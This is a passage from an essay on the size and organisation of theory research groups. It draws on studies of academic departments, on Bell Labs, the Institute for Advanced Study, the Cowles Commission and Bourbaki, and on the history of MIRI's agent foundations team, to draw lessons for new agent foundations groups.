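For computer science, which might have been a better guide, the fit produced three candidates for critical mass, at about 6, 16 and 25. Kenna and Berche suspect that the subject mixes several disciplines with different working habits.

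### Does size cause quality?

A strong department wins grants and attracts good applicants, so it grows. This alone could produce the pattern in the British scores. Kenna and Berche agree that this happens but deny that it is the main cause. If it were, they argue, size would keep rising with quality up to the top of the scale, and there would be no bend.

That argument works only if the bend is sharp, and their later paper casts doubt on this. For applied mathematics, the breakpoint model explained 74.2% of the variation in quality, and a smooth logarithmic curve explained 72.8%. For statistics, a cubic curve did slightly better than the breakpoint model. A smooth curve could easily arise if good departments attract people but universities have a limited number of posts. In economics, the change in slope is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

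The statistics result also depended on leaving out one group, a joint submission of 30 people from Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt universities. It was the largest in the subject and scored below average. With that group included, quality seemed to rise up to about 24 people and then fall. Kenna and Berche removed it because staff from two universities were not one cohesive group. This is a reasonable view, but they reached it after seeing the result.

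Berche and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who looked for critical mass in citation counts did not find it. This does not refute the pair-counting model, because those researchers were looking for a size below which work is poor, and the model does not predict one. But it does mean that the model depends heavily on the panels' grades, and panels may favor large and famous departments. In physics, the correlation between the panels' quality scores and citations per head was only 0.48.

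A better test needs groups that lost members for reasons unrelated to their research.

### Mathematicians who lost their colleagues

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, which included most professors. Within two years, German universities had lost 18.3% of their mathematicians. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematics staff, including Richard Courant, while some other departments lost nobody. The economist Fabian Waldinger used the unaffected departments as a comparison group.

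In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed the careers of people who earned mathematics doctorates at German universities between 1923 and 1938. Those whose departments lost eminent staff did much worse. A one-standard-deviation increase in staff quality, measured by citations, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of becoming a full professor by 10. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, when the average former student had about 11.

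For established researchers, however, neither the number nor the quality of departmental colleagues had a detectable effect on output. Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2009), the working paper behind a 2012 article, compared the output of physicists, chemists and mathematicians before and after the expulsions. For mathematicians, the estimates rule out a gain of more than 0.035 top-journal papers a year for each one-unit increase in colleagues' average quality, when average output was 0.33 papers a year. Waldinger also found no effect when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism as peers, such as the other theoretical physicists in a department.

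Waldinger found no sign that promotions differed between affected and unaffected departments. This is evidence against the concern that the expulsions opened up posts, and that competition for them could have hidden the damage by making the people who remained work harder.

Physicists who lost a coauthor of average quality did become less productive, by about 13%, and chemists by 16.5%. The drop came entirely from losing recent coauthors, those they had published with in the previous four years. Mathematicians wrote together too rarely for him to make the same estimate. In another version of the paper's abstract, he explains the contrast by saying that young researchers depend on the local department because they do not yet have a professional network outside it. Many of the coauthors worked at different universities and kept in touch by letter.

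The collapse of the Soviet Union provides a larger test, limited to mathematicians. *Which Peers Matter?* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) studies 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated after the collapse. It compares how much those who stayed went on to publish, depending on whether they had lost people who worked on the same topics, people in the same department, or coauthors.

Before leaving, the emigrants had published about twice as much as those who stayed, so they were not a random sample. Borjas and Doran therefore used the share of a mathematician's peers who had Jewish surnames to predict how many would leave. Jewish mathematicians had faced discrimination and could settle in Israel, and 17.4% of those with Jewish surnames emigrated, against 7.8% of the others. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet collapse, so mathematicians in the 1980s could hardly have chosen a department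 or topic with the emigration in mind.

- **Same topic.** When 10% of the people working on similar topics left, those who stayed published 7 to 8% more. Borjas and Doran attribute this to less competition for posts, funds and journal space.
- **Same department.** Losing departmental colleagues had no consistent effect, whatever the colleagues' quality.
- **Coauthors.** Losing coauthors made no difference to the average mathematician. But among the 5% with the best coauthors, output fell by about 8% for every 10% of coauthors who left.

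Mathematicians who lost outstanding coauthors published less work of their own as well as fewer joint papers. Borjas and Doran suggest that these mathematicians missed the casual conversations in which people try out ideas.

In both upheavals, about sixty years apart, sharing a department did little for the output of established mathematicians, but working closely with a particular person could do a great deal. This makes it likely that much of the rise in the British scores comes from good departments attracting people. It also suggests that b applies to pairs who work together, and is close to zero for two people who only share a department.

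These results don't transfer perfectly to agent foundations. Both studies of established researchers rely mainly on paper counts, which would barely reflect the help of a colleague who talks someone out of a bad definition. People in a university department also work on many unrelated problems, whereas members of a small theory group usually share one. And researchers gained from losing others on the same topic because they had been competing for a limited number of posts. Members of one group with secure funding would not compete this way, although separate groups applying to the same few funders might.

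That competition can make researchers less productive. In an earlier study, Borjas and Doran found that this happened to American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the arriving emigrants. The emigrants' own work made up for the loss, but there was no evidence that they greatly increased the total. More theorists will not necessarily produce much more theory if the number of posts stays fixed.

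### Why mathematicians write together more often

The Soviet collapse also released a large body of unfamiliar mathematics, which let researchers test one explanation for the growth of author teams. According to the "knowledge burden" hypothesis, each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, so people specialise more narrowly and need collaborators who know the rest. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, compared the three subfields of theoretical mathematics where Soviet work had been strongest with the three where it had been weakest, leaving out every paper with a Soviet author.

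In the Soviet-rich subfields, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 in the twenty years before 1990 to 1.78 in the twenty years after. In the Soviet-poor subfields, it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. After adjustment for lasting differences between subfields and for year-to-year changes, teams grew about 8% more in subfields that received more Soviet knowledge. Mathematicians in those subfields also cited more Soviet work and published in fewer specialised areas.

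Competition from Soviet immigrants might also have pushed people to collaborate. To check this, Agrawal and colleagues looked at journals local to Japan, where few Soviet mathematicians settled, and found the same pattern. Competition therefore looks like an unlikely explanation, although the check can't rule it out entirely because mathematicians move between countries.

Agent foundations has a short literature of its own, but its problems draw on logic, probability, game theory and learning theory, and few people know all of these well. A second or third member is therefore probably more useful if their training differs from that of the existing members. Even so, new knowledge did not lead mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields to form large teams. It made them more likely to find a partner, but the average paper still had fewer than two authors.

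### Working at a distance

If the useful unit is a pair who work closely, a group need not share a building, though distance may make such pairs harder to form. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, used 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 to compare author teams based in one city with teams spread over several. The share of papers with a positive disruption score was 28% for teams in one city and 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart.

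Most of this difference disappeared in comparisons of papers by the same people, adjusted for field, period, team size and other factors. The shares were then 20.4% and 19.5%, and the index used to measure them has serious problems. Papers by distant teams also received more citations in their first five years.

Lin and colleagues' evidence on who did what is more relevant to theorists. They collected nearly 90,000 author contribution statements from four journals, including *Nature* and *PLOS ONE*. The same scientist helped to conceive the research in 63% of cases when working with people in the same city, and in 51% when working remotely. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that ideas are hard to develop at a distance while they are still vague. However, participation in writing fell almost as much, from 60% to 49%, and in data analysis from 58% to 50%. Only participation in experiments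 held steady. Remote authors may simply have had smaller roles, often because someone recruited them for one task.

Junior researchers seem to lose more when teams are remote. In local teams, two authors conceived the research together about as often when their citation counts were far apart as when they were similar. In remote teams, they did so 33% of the time when they had equal citations, but only 23% when one had ten thousand times as many as the other. This fits Waldinger's finding that students, but not professors, depended on their local department.

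Distance still affects who works with whom, despite video calls and email. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports that collaboration between cities falls as distance grows, and that the effect on international collaboration has generally become stronger over time. Distance has a much smaller effect on citations, so people read distant work more readily than they collaborate on it.

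None of this evidence covers a remote organisation such as Dovetail, whose members share an employer or programme and can talk every day. In these studies, a team counts as remote if its authors listed addresses in different cities, and most of the authors were not theorists. The case for moving people to one place is weak if they already work well together, but stronger for newcomers and for the early months of a project, when nobody can yet write the problem down. A remote group could meet some of this need by bringing people together for several weeks when someone joins or a project starts, though these studies did not test such visits.

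### Minimum size and dependence on one person

An established theorist can do good work with one or two close collaborators, who may live elsewhere. A group meant to last and to train people needs more, mainly because people leave. When one person leaves a group of N, the group loses 2/N of its pairs of colleagues, which is every pair in a group of two, half in a group of four and a third in a group of six. Four to six people working on connected problems therefore seems a sensible minimum for a lasting group. This judgement rests on simple arithmetic and on what happened to doctoral students, and no study has established this threshold.

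The breakpoints for applied mathematics and economics suggest that about a dozen people at most can work as one group. An organisation as large as Resolution plans to be would contain several groups.

A group can have several members and still depend on one strong person. Six people who all talk to one another form 15 pairs, but if five of them talk only to the leader, there are only five pairs. When the leader leaves, the first group still has ten pairs and the second has none. The Soviet results suggest that losing an outstanding collaborator is the most damaging loss, and that it also harms the work people do alone. A sensible way to reduce this risk is to have a second person who can judge the work, and to make sure each junior member has a collaborator other than the leader, inside or outside the group.

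A group is probably too small if work on a problem stops whenever one person is away, or if a junior member has only one person who can judge a proposed definition. A group may have split if members can no longer explain what the others are stuck on, if they learn of one another's results only through the leader, or if two subgroups unintentionally define the same term differently.

A director can check for a split by asking each member whom they talked to about an unsolved problem in the past month, then drawing the pairs as a diagram. If a group of 12 has 30 active pairs, all of them inside two separate sets of six, its strength in the earlier example is 15.0 rather than 18.6, and getting the two halves to talk will do more for it than hiring a thirteenth person. Splitting is not always bad, though. Berche and colleagues note that some of the best groups are slightly larger than the breakpoint,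 and suggest that these groups communicate unusually well, although they did not measure communication. In the 2008 exercise, the top-ranked physics group was Lancaster's, with 26 people, while the largest was Cambridge's, with 141.

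## Four historical groups and the forms of organisation they tried

Anyone forming a group of four to twelve theorists has to decide who will choose their problems, who will criticise their drafts and who will pay. Twentieth-century theorists tried at least four arrangements. Bell Labs, the research company of the American telephone monopoly, had a mathematics department that served its engineers. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton gave eminent scholars salaries and no duties. The Cowles Commission, an economics institute, had a research director who put a small staff to work on one main question. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians, had no director and made decisions unanimously.

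### A service department: mathematics at Bell Labs

In May 1922, Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system, set up a mathematics section for engineering groups that could not afford a mathematician of their own. The section consisted of Thornton Fry and a few assistants who did computations. According to Bell Labs' *A History of Engineering and Science in the Bell System* (1984), it joined the newly formed Bell Labs in 1925, and by the early 1980s it had about 55 mathematicians.

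At first, engineers set the problems and their departments paid for the answers. In the 1930s Fry also gained control of a fund for work that no engineering department had ordered. According to his 1934 authorisation, some of this work was so "definitely exploratory in character" that it could not be handled as separate projects. As more of this work succeeded, Fry's department became less of a consultancy and more of a research group.

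Fry soon recruited other mathematicians, some from elsewhere in the Bell System. In *Industrial Mathematics* (1941), he estimated that American industry employed about 150 mathematicians, not counting actuaries and statisticians, and would need about ten new ones a year. Most of the 150 had trained as physicists or engineers, because no American university taught the mixture of subjects the work required. They had to be exceptional, but they didn't need a doctorate. Edward Molina, one of the Bell System's experts on probability, had only a high-school diploma.

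The engineers who used the results also judged them, sometimes badly. Before 1910 George Campbell, a Bell mathematician, invented the wave filter, a circuit that lets some frequencies through and blocks others. The company's patent attorney did not understand the mathematics, and in 1913 its chief engineer wanted to drop the application because of its "slender novelty". Two years later the company needed filters to carry several calls on one line, and it filed two patents. An engineer with a talent for writing had to rewrite Campbell's mathematics before his colleagues could use it.

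The mathematicians could mislead the engineers too. In 1922 John Carson showed that frequency modulation would not save bandwidth. Many engineers, and Carson himself, concluded that it had little promise, and were surprised when Edwin Armstrong of Columbia University used it to suppress noise in 1936.

Claude Shannon published the department's most famous result, his theory of information, in 1948, though no engineer had asked for it. Two Bell engineers had come close to it in the 1920s. Harry Nyquist worked out that a telegraph sending k signals a second, each chosen from m possibilities, transmits "intelligence" at a rate proportional to k log m. Ralph Hartley extended the idea to any medium, measuring the information in a message of n symbols from an alphabet of s symbols as n log s. According to Nautilus' *How Information Got Re-Invented* (2017), Nyquist, who still had to produce practical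 results, left "intelligence" vague and turned to other work.

Shannon's definition allows for some symbols being more likely than others. If the symbols are independent and symbol i has probability pᵢ, the average information per symbol, in bits, is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₛ log₂ pₛ)

With two equally likely symbols, H is 1, the same as Hartley's measure. If one of the two occurs 90% of the time, H falls to about 0.47, while Hartley's measure stays at 1. The difference matters because engineers can use H to calculate how far they can compress a predictable message.

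Shannon began writing the theory down in 1941, mainly at home in the evenings, and discussed it with very few colleagues. During the war, Bell Labs grew from 4,600 employees to more than 9,000 and took on over a thousand military projects. *A Six-Day Workweek*, a chapter of Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's 2017 biography of Shannon, reports that he disliked this work, although his assignments on secrecy systems introduced him to advanced computing technology.

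A service department therefore deserves only part of the credit for information theory. Bell Labs supplied a salary, the earlier work by Nyquist and Hartley, and colleagues who could follow the argument, but Shannon found the definition largely in his own time. Still, Brockway McMillan, who had the office next door, believed that Shannon could not have succeeded in any other department. In a letter that Soni and Goodman quote in *Professor Shannon*, another chapter of the biography, Shannon called his freedom "something of a special favor". He wrote the letter when he was leaving for a professorship at MIT, although Bell Labs had offered him more money. He said that after fifteen years he felt "a little stale and unproductive".

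The other risk for a service department is that its host may change. In Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks*, a theoretical physicist with 41 years at Bell Labs says that one corporate spin-off took a third of the physics group and the sale of the fibre-optics business removed another 50 people. An agent foundations group inside an AI company would face the same risk. It would hear early about the problems that puzzle the company's engineers, but it would need a budget like Fry's and a promise that the budget would survive a change of management.

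### An institute without duties: the Institute for Advanced Study

The educator Abraham Flexner founded the Institute in 1930, with money from the department-store owner Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld. Its professors hold permanent posts, choose their own problems and have no classes to teach. By 1935 the School of Mathematics had six professors, including Albert Einstein, Hermann Weyl and John von Neumann. The whole Institute now has about 25 professors, as well as temporary visitors. Its endowment was $785 million in 2020, or about $31 million per professor, though the money also supports the visitors and the buildings.

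Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, severely criticised this arrangement in his 1986 lecture *You and Your Research*. He said that the Institute "has ruined more good scientists than any institution has created". He thought their work had been superb before they arrived and was only good afterwards.

Hamming thought that fame was part of the problem. After a great success, people find it hard to work on small problems, including ones that might grow into large ones. *Hamming's talk*, a summary of the lecture, gives Einstein's search for a unified field theory and Shannon's later career as his two examples. Shannon spent that career at Bell Labs and MIT, so famous scientists face this danger anywhere, and we can learn little from it about the Institute in particular.

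The physicist Richard Feynman, who had watched the Institute's professors while he was at Princeton, blamed the lack of duties. He argued in his memoirs that everyone has periods without ideas. Teachers can at least feel useful during them, and their students' questions may suggest something new. The Institute's professors had no students or experimenters to talk to, so in his view a theorist who ran out of ideas felt guilty and still had none.

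The usual reply is that Kurt Gödel and von Neumann worked at the Institute, and both did do great work there. Gödel had proved his incompleteness theorems before he arrived, but he presented his work on the consistency of the continuum hypothesis in lectures at the Institute, and in 1949 he published a solution of Einstein's equations that permits travel into the past. While he was a professor there, von Neumann wrote *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* with the economist Oskar Morgenstern and led the construction of one of the first modern computers. But he is weak evidence in favour of a life without duties, because he advised the army, the Los Alamos laboratory and others, who gave him a constant supply of problems.

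Hamming's comparison also ignores regression to the mean. The Institute hired people because they had recently done extraordinary work, and most such people do less well afterwards, wherever they go. Measuring the Institute's effect would require comparing its professors with equally distinguished people of the same age who stayed elsewhere. Neither Hamming nor Feynman did this, so their criticisms are only informed suspicions.

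For agent foundations, permanent posts without duties would suit a few established theorists who already have collaborators and know how to find problems, but would do much less for newcomers. The German doctoral students Waldinger studied depended heavily on the quality of their departments, and a professor with no duties does not have to supervise anyone.

### A programme under a research director: the Cowles Commission

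Alfred Cowles, an investment adviser, stopped publishing his market forecasts in 1931, having decided after the crash of 1929 that he did not understand the economy. The next year he founded and funded a research institute in Colorado Springs. It moved to Chicago in 1939, where the university gave it four rent-free rooms. Jacob Marschak became research director in January 1943, and Tjalling Koopmans succeeded him in 1948. After the war the research associates usually held university posts as well, so Cowles did not have to support them alone.

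Under Marschak the staff shared a question: how can anyone estimate an economic relationship when several relationships hold at once? Suppose that an economist has yearly figures for the price p and quantity q of wheat, and wants to know how demand responds to price. Each year's figures have to satisfy two equations:

- demand: q = a − bp + u
- supply: q = c + dp + v

Here u and v are chance disturbances, such as changes in taste or in the weather. If the economist takes the obvious approach of fitting a line to a plot of quantity against price, its slope will be neither −b nor d. If the disturbances are independent and equally variable, the slope tends to (d − b)/2. With b = d = 1 it tends to zero, so the economist would wrongly conclude that price has no effect on either buyers or sellers, and would grow more confident of this with more data.

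The solution requires outside knowledge, for example that rainfall affects supply but not demand. Wet and dry years then shift the supply curve along a fixed demand curve, and rainfall's effect on quantity divided by its effect on price equals −b. The economist still cannot estimate d from these data, because no observed variable shifts demand. More generally, in a system of G equations, an economist who relies on knowing which variables each equation leaves out can estimate an equation only if it leaves out at least G − 1 of the system's variables. Here G is 2, and only the demand equation meets this condition, because it leaves out rainfall and the supply equation leaves out nothing.

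This question divided naturally into jobs for different people. Some could work out which equations it was possible to estimate, while statisticians such as T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin looked for good methods of estimation and Lawrence Klein built models of the American economy. They all used the same notation, so each could use the others' results. In its account of the econometrics programme, the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, names only twelve people, some of whom were never regular staff. The main results appeared in a long 1944 paper by Trygve Haavelmo and in two collections, from 1950 and 1953, that Koopmans edited or co-edited.

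The programme came mostly from Haavelmo, not Marschak. Haavelmo was a Norwegian whom Cowles never managed to hire long-term. Bjerkholt (2013) tells the story from letters and archives in *Trygve Haavelmo at the Cowles Commission*. In July 1939, when he was 27, Haavelmo came to the Commission's summer conference, where he met Abraham Wald, a mathematician who had recently left Vienna, and renewed his acquaintance with Marschak. He spent the next two years working out how to treat economic relationships as statements about probability.

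Wald was Haavelmo's main critic. They talked at two Cowles conferences and in New York, and in June 1941 Haavelmo persuaded Wald to spend a month with him in a remote part of Maine, where Wald helped with the hardest mathematical sections. Haavelmo acknowledged rewriting several parts of the manuscript after their discussions. The close criticism came from one person who knew the subject well, as in Garrabrant's work with Demski.

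Few people noticed the result at first. Haavelmo handed out fewer than 100 copies of the 1941 manuscript, and Bjerkholt counts no more than four or five citations in journals before the 1944 version replaced it. Marschak saw its importance, helped get it published and built the Commission's research around it. He also tried repeatedly to hire Haavelmo and Wald, mostly without success. Wald stayed at Columbia University, where he also worked for the wartime Statistical Research Group.

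Luck played a large part too. Haavelmo had nearly given up hope of a Rockefeller fellowship when he received one in November 1939. Bjerkholt argues that without it Haavelmo would have been back in Norway before the German invasion of April 1940, and that economists would probably never have heard of him. A modest grant to one person therefore mattered as much as anything the Commission did for its own staff.

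The arrangement depended on having the right director, and Cowles often had trouble finding one. Bjerkholt describes three searches between 1937 and the end of 1942, and the post was empty from 1937 until 1939. In 1953 the Commission invited Kenneth Arrow to become director, but he did not take the post. The Commission moved to Yale in 1955 and became the Cowles Foundation.

The most useful detail for agent foundations is that the formalisation came before the staff. By 1941 Haavelmo had turned an informal worry into a mathematical question with a recognisable answer, and Marschak organised a staff around it two years later. If Marschak had hired the same people in 1938 and given them a premature formulation, he might have kept them all busy on the wrong problem. Similarly, ten extra people working on logical induction before February 2016 would have had no agreed definition to work from,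 whereas afterwards there were many theorems to prove.

### A self-governing collective: Bourbaki

In 1934 André Weil and Henri Cartan were teaching calculus at the University of Strasbourg from a textbook they disliked. Cartan asked Weil so often how to present the material that Weil suggested they write a replacement. About ten mathematicians soon began meeting to plan it, and in the summer of 1935 they chose a collective pen name, Nicolas Bourbaki. The textbook grew into a treatise on the foundations of most of mathematics.

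Borel (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years with Nicolas Bourbaki, 1949–1973*, writes that Bourbaki usually met three times a year, twice for a week and once for about two weeks, with roughly seven hours of discussion a day. A member read a draft aloud, line by line, and anyone could interrupt. Borel's first impression was of several people shouting monologues at once. Decades later he read a lecture in which Weil explained that the disorder was deliberate, because any attempt at organisation would have produced "a treatise like any other". Borel agrees that new ideas appeared far more often after a stormy discussion than after a quiet one.

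Every member of Bourbaki had a veto, and everyone had to take an interest in every topic. A specialist wrote the first draft of a chapter, but any member might have to write the next, and six or more drafts were common. The members called this the control of specialists by non-specialists. It took a lot of work, which did not always lead to publication. They discussed a manuscript by Weil of more than 260 pages, and Roger Godement then added about 150 more, but the group never published anything on the subject. No member received credit for the chapters the group did publish.

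Bourbaki chose its own members, after inviting likely candidates to a meeting. Admission could be very informal. According to an article in Nautilus, a recent recruit, Antoine Chambert-Loir, learned that he had joined when he saw himself listed as a member in a meeting report. Members had to retire at fifty, a rule the group enforced strictly after Weil announced his own retirement in 1956. Members earned their living from university posts, so the group did not need a patron to pay them.

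The six books on basic mathematics were essentially complete by the end of the 1950s, and they influenced how mathematicians everywhere wrote and thought. The members also learned a great deal. Jean Dieudonné said he would not have done even a quarter of his own mathematics if he had not been obliged to write about subjects he did not know.

Borel says this slow procedure finished anything because the members were exceptionally committed and because they had Dieudonné, who wrote a few pages for Bourbaki almost every morning for about twenty-five years and prepared some thirty volumes for the printer. The group also had more leadership than its rules suggest. The founders carried extra weight in important decisions, and by general agreement Weil had the whole plan in his head almost from the start.

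The group ran into trouble when the founders retired and it had to choose a new direction. In March 1957, a year after Weil's letter, the members were discussing a short draft on sheaves, a tool that several branches of geometry needed. Alexander Grothendieck objected that they should first lay much more general foundations, and three months later he brought two drafts totalling 262 pages. Borel feared that this would lead to foundations for the foundations. Other members wanted to write useful books on topics they already understood. There was no majority vote to settle the matter, and the group was close to paralysis for about a year.

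Bourbaki recovered by summarising the facts it needed about manifolds (curved spaces of any dimension) without settling the foundations. Some very good work followed. One member apologetically presented a draft of about 70 pages on root systems, a technical topic in algebra. About seven members worked on it until it became a 288-page book, one of Bourbaki's most successful, and Borel says none of them could have written it alone. Even so, he believes the disputes cost the group momentum that it never fully regained.

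Unanimity worked while the members agreed on what they were making. They were organising mathematics that already existed, and they could all recognise a clear and general account of it. Grothendieck's plan was partly meant to supply foundations for mathematics nobody had done yet, and the group had no way to decide whether it was worth the years it would take. Agent foundations mostly has the same problem. If each of six theorists could veto a definition, the group might never keep one long enough to find out what followed from it.

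A small group could still borrow Bourbaki's way of reading drafts. Someone who has to explain a proposed definition line by line to colleagues from other specialities will quickly discover its hidden assumptions. This takes a few days and doesn't require giving anyone a veto.

### The problem with studying only successes

In 2019 Stefan Torges, who worked at the Effective Altruism Foundation in Berlin, reviewed seven famous teams to find what they had in common. They were the RAND Corporation, the Santa Fe Institute, Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, Bell Labs, the aircraft designers at Lockheed's Skunk Works, the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Torges concluded that such teams tend to have excellent researchers, a clear purpose, a leader with research experience, a lot of freedom, and a place where people meet. His best guess was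 that they should have fewer than about 15 members, but he would not have been very surprised if the right number were around 100.

He found the teams by asking people which groups had been influential and by reading books about great groups. He acknowledged that this gave him a tiny sample and no comparison group. He also considered the Institute for Advanced Study and the Cowles Foundation but left them out, mainly because he could not find enough about their inner workings.

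We need to compare successful groups with failed ones to learn whether a trait is associated with success. Suppose that one theory group in twenty succeeds and that every successful group has a clear purpose. If 90% of the failed groups also have one, a group with a clear purpose has a 5.5% chance of success, barely above the average of 5%. If only 20% of the failed groups have one, its chance is about 21%. A study of only the successful groups could not distinguish these two cases, because every group in it would have a clear purpose either way.

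Besides seven famous teams, Torges used two broad reviews of research on productive groups, one of which found a correlation of 0.49 between a shared vision and a team's innovation. The reviews are more informative than the famous cases because they include ordinary teams. But most of their evidence concerns workplaces in general, and a team may find it easier to agree on a vision when its work is going well.

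The same problem affects the evidence from Bell Labs, the Institute, Cowles and Bourbaki. They were all small in their formative years, but so were many theory groups that nobody has written about. Better evidence would come from groups with similar people, in the same field and period, that used the same form of organisation and failed. Ideally someone would list the groups before knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every theory group a foundation funded in a given year and following them all for fifteen years.

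One such failure is Bourbaki itself, a generation later. Pierre Cartier, a former member and secretary of the group, told Senechal in an interview for *The Mathematical Intelligencer* that in the 1980s it no longer had a stated goal except winning a long legal battle. Dieudonné had known every word of the treatise and Cartier had known most of it, but nobody after them knew all forty volumes. The group still wrote anonymously and made members retire at fifty, so those rules cannot explain its earlier success on their own. Cartier's account suggests that the group lacked a goal and someone to keep the work coherent. But it had lost both at about the same time, and mathematics had also changed, so we cannot tell how much each loss mattered.

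Cowles can also be compared with its own past. It had the same patron before and after Marschak took over in 1943, and it had been in Chicago since 1939, but most of the work economists remember it for came after that change. Money and a good location were evidently not enough. Marschak already had Haavelmo's formalisation when he arrived, so the difference may not have been due to his leadership. The closest comparison for a new agent foundations group is MIRI's former team, which had similar people and worked on similar problems.

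These cases are too few to rank the four forms, but they suggest that a group that already has a question several people can work on should probably start as a programme under a research director. It should also protect some time and money for work outside the programme, since Shannon and Haavelmo both reached their definitions without a director assigning them the work. A group without such a question should stay very small, or support individuals, until somebody finds one.

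Each row of the table is based mainly on one group, and the last column is a judgement about how well that form of organisation would carry over to agent foundations.

| Form | What it needs | How it tends to fail | Fit with agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service department (Bell Labs) | A host with hard problems, people who can explain mathematics to engineers, and a separate budget for exploration | Immediate requests crowd out definitions, or the host changes its plans | Moderate inside an AI company that protects the budget; poor without that protection |
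| Institute without duties (Institute for Advanced Study) | A large endowment and people who can find their own problems and critics | Isolation, or reluctance to work on small problems after a great success | Good for a few established theorists; poor for newcomers |
| Programme under a research director (Cowles) | A question that divides into connected jobs, and a director who can recognise a good formalisation | The question is premature, or nobody suitable succeeds the director | Good once a promising formalisation exists |
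| Self-governing collective (Bourbaki) | Agreement on the product, great commitment, outside salaries and someone who finishes the drafts | Deadlock over direction, and loss of purpose when the founders leave | Poor for choosing new definitions; good for criticising drafts and writing up settled theory |

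## What happened to MIRI's agent foundations team

MIRI employed a team of agent foundations researchers for about ten years and let it go in June 2024. The team's history is the nearest precedent for a new group. In December 2020 MIRI announced that a separate research programme, begun in 2017 and reliant on writing software, had "largely failed". Readers can easily mistake this for a verdict on agent foundations.

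### The turn to mathematics

Before 2013, MIRI did research, ran an annual conference and taught courses in rationality. It then handed the conference and courses to other organisations to concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name for AI that improves itself while keeping humane values. In its strategy for that year, MIRI (2013) separated mathematical problems from "philosophy problems", which nobody could yet state precisely.

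One of the mathematical problems was the Löbian obstacle. A consistent formal system cannot prove the general claim that everything it proves is true, so an AI that acts only on proofs would struggle to trust a successor that reasons the same way. Extrapolating human values was a philosophical problem. MIRI hoped to turn all such problems into mathematics eventually, as Shannon had done with information. It started with the ones that were already mathematical because it was easier to pay for good work on them, and because mathematicians could work on them without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. Gowers, for example, had commented on a recent draft within hours. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the change led to about as much public technical research in one year as in all the earlier years combined.

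Academics who thought the subject important still did not know where to begin. According to MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), they usually asked, "What could my students and I do about it?" Fallenstein and a colleague, Nate Soares, answered with a list of open problems, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, whose title gave the field its name. A forum post, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, announced the list.

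### Staff, money and results

At the start of 2015, the research staff were Fallenstein, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), Patrick LaVictoire, Taylor, Andrew Critch and Garrabrant joined in 2015 and Soares moved into management, leaving six researchers. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists five more research hires, including Demski and Sam Eisenstat. By 2018 Garrabrant was leading the agent foundations work.

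The spending figures below are total expenses from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. They cover all of MIRI, because the filings do not list the agent foundations team separately.

| Year | Spending ($ million) | Main change in research |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.70 | Turn to mathematics |
| 2014 | 0.95 | First technical agenda |
| 2015 | 1.65 | Research staff grow from three to six |
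| 2016 | 1.76 | Logical induction |
| 2017 | 2.12 | Software programme begins; at least five research hires |
| 2018 | 3.66 | New policy of not publishing by default; three research hires |
| 2019 | 6.05 | Recruitment continues |
| 2020 | 7.72 | Staff at their largest; leaders lose hope in the software programme |
| 2021 | 6.81 | Both programmes continue on a smaller scale |
| 2022 | 5.33 | Search for a new strategy continues |
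| 2023 | 6.88 | Communications and policy take priority |
| 2024 | 6.51 | Agent foundations team leaves |

MIRI spent $5.1 million in the four years to 2016, when the team found logical induction, and $19.5 million in the next four. Much of the extra money went on the software programme, recruitment and a new office, so the increase does not mean that agent foundations became less efficient.

Soares and Garrabrant also scored each year's progress, from 1 for "limited" to 5 for "sizable". The scores up to 2017 come from MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), and those for 2018 from MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019).

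| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models (how an agent models a world that contains it, including its uncertainty about logic) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Robust delegation (how to build a capable agent that one can trust with a task) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The researchers scored their own work, and one large result counted for more than many small ones. The score for world-models fell to 2 in the year after logical induction, as Soares had predicted. The drop in 2018 is harder to interpret because that year's scores cover only published work, and MIRI published a smaller share of its work than Garrabrant had expected.

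The team's later output was mostly conceptual. In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Garrabrant and Demski recast the whole agenda as the open problem of how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of its own environment. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a framework that derives the boundary between an agent and its environment from how one chooses to divide up a situation, whereas the standard model assumes a fixed boundary. The same year, Appel and Kosoy, who was then an outside associate of MIRI, published infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among one's hypotheses.

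### The software programme

By 2017 Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares had ideas for a different approach. *2018 update* (Soares 2018) describes the new programme as building software to test researchers' intuitions. Its most ambitious aim was to find a replacement for gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, so that people could understand the resulting systems from the start. MIRI ran the programme alongside agent foundations, and both had the same broad purpose of "deconfusion", Soares's term for becoming able to think about a topic without talking nonsense.

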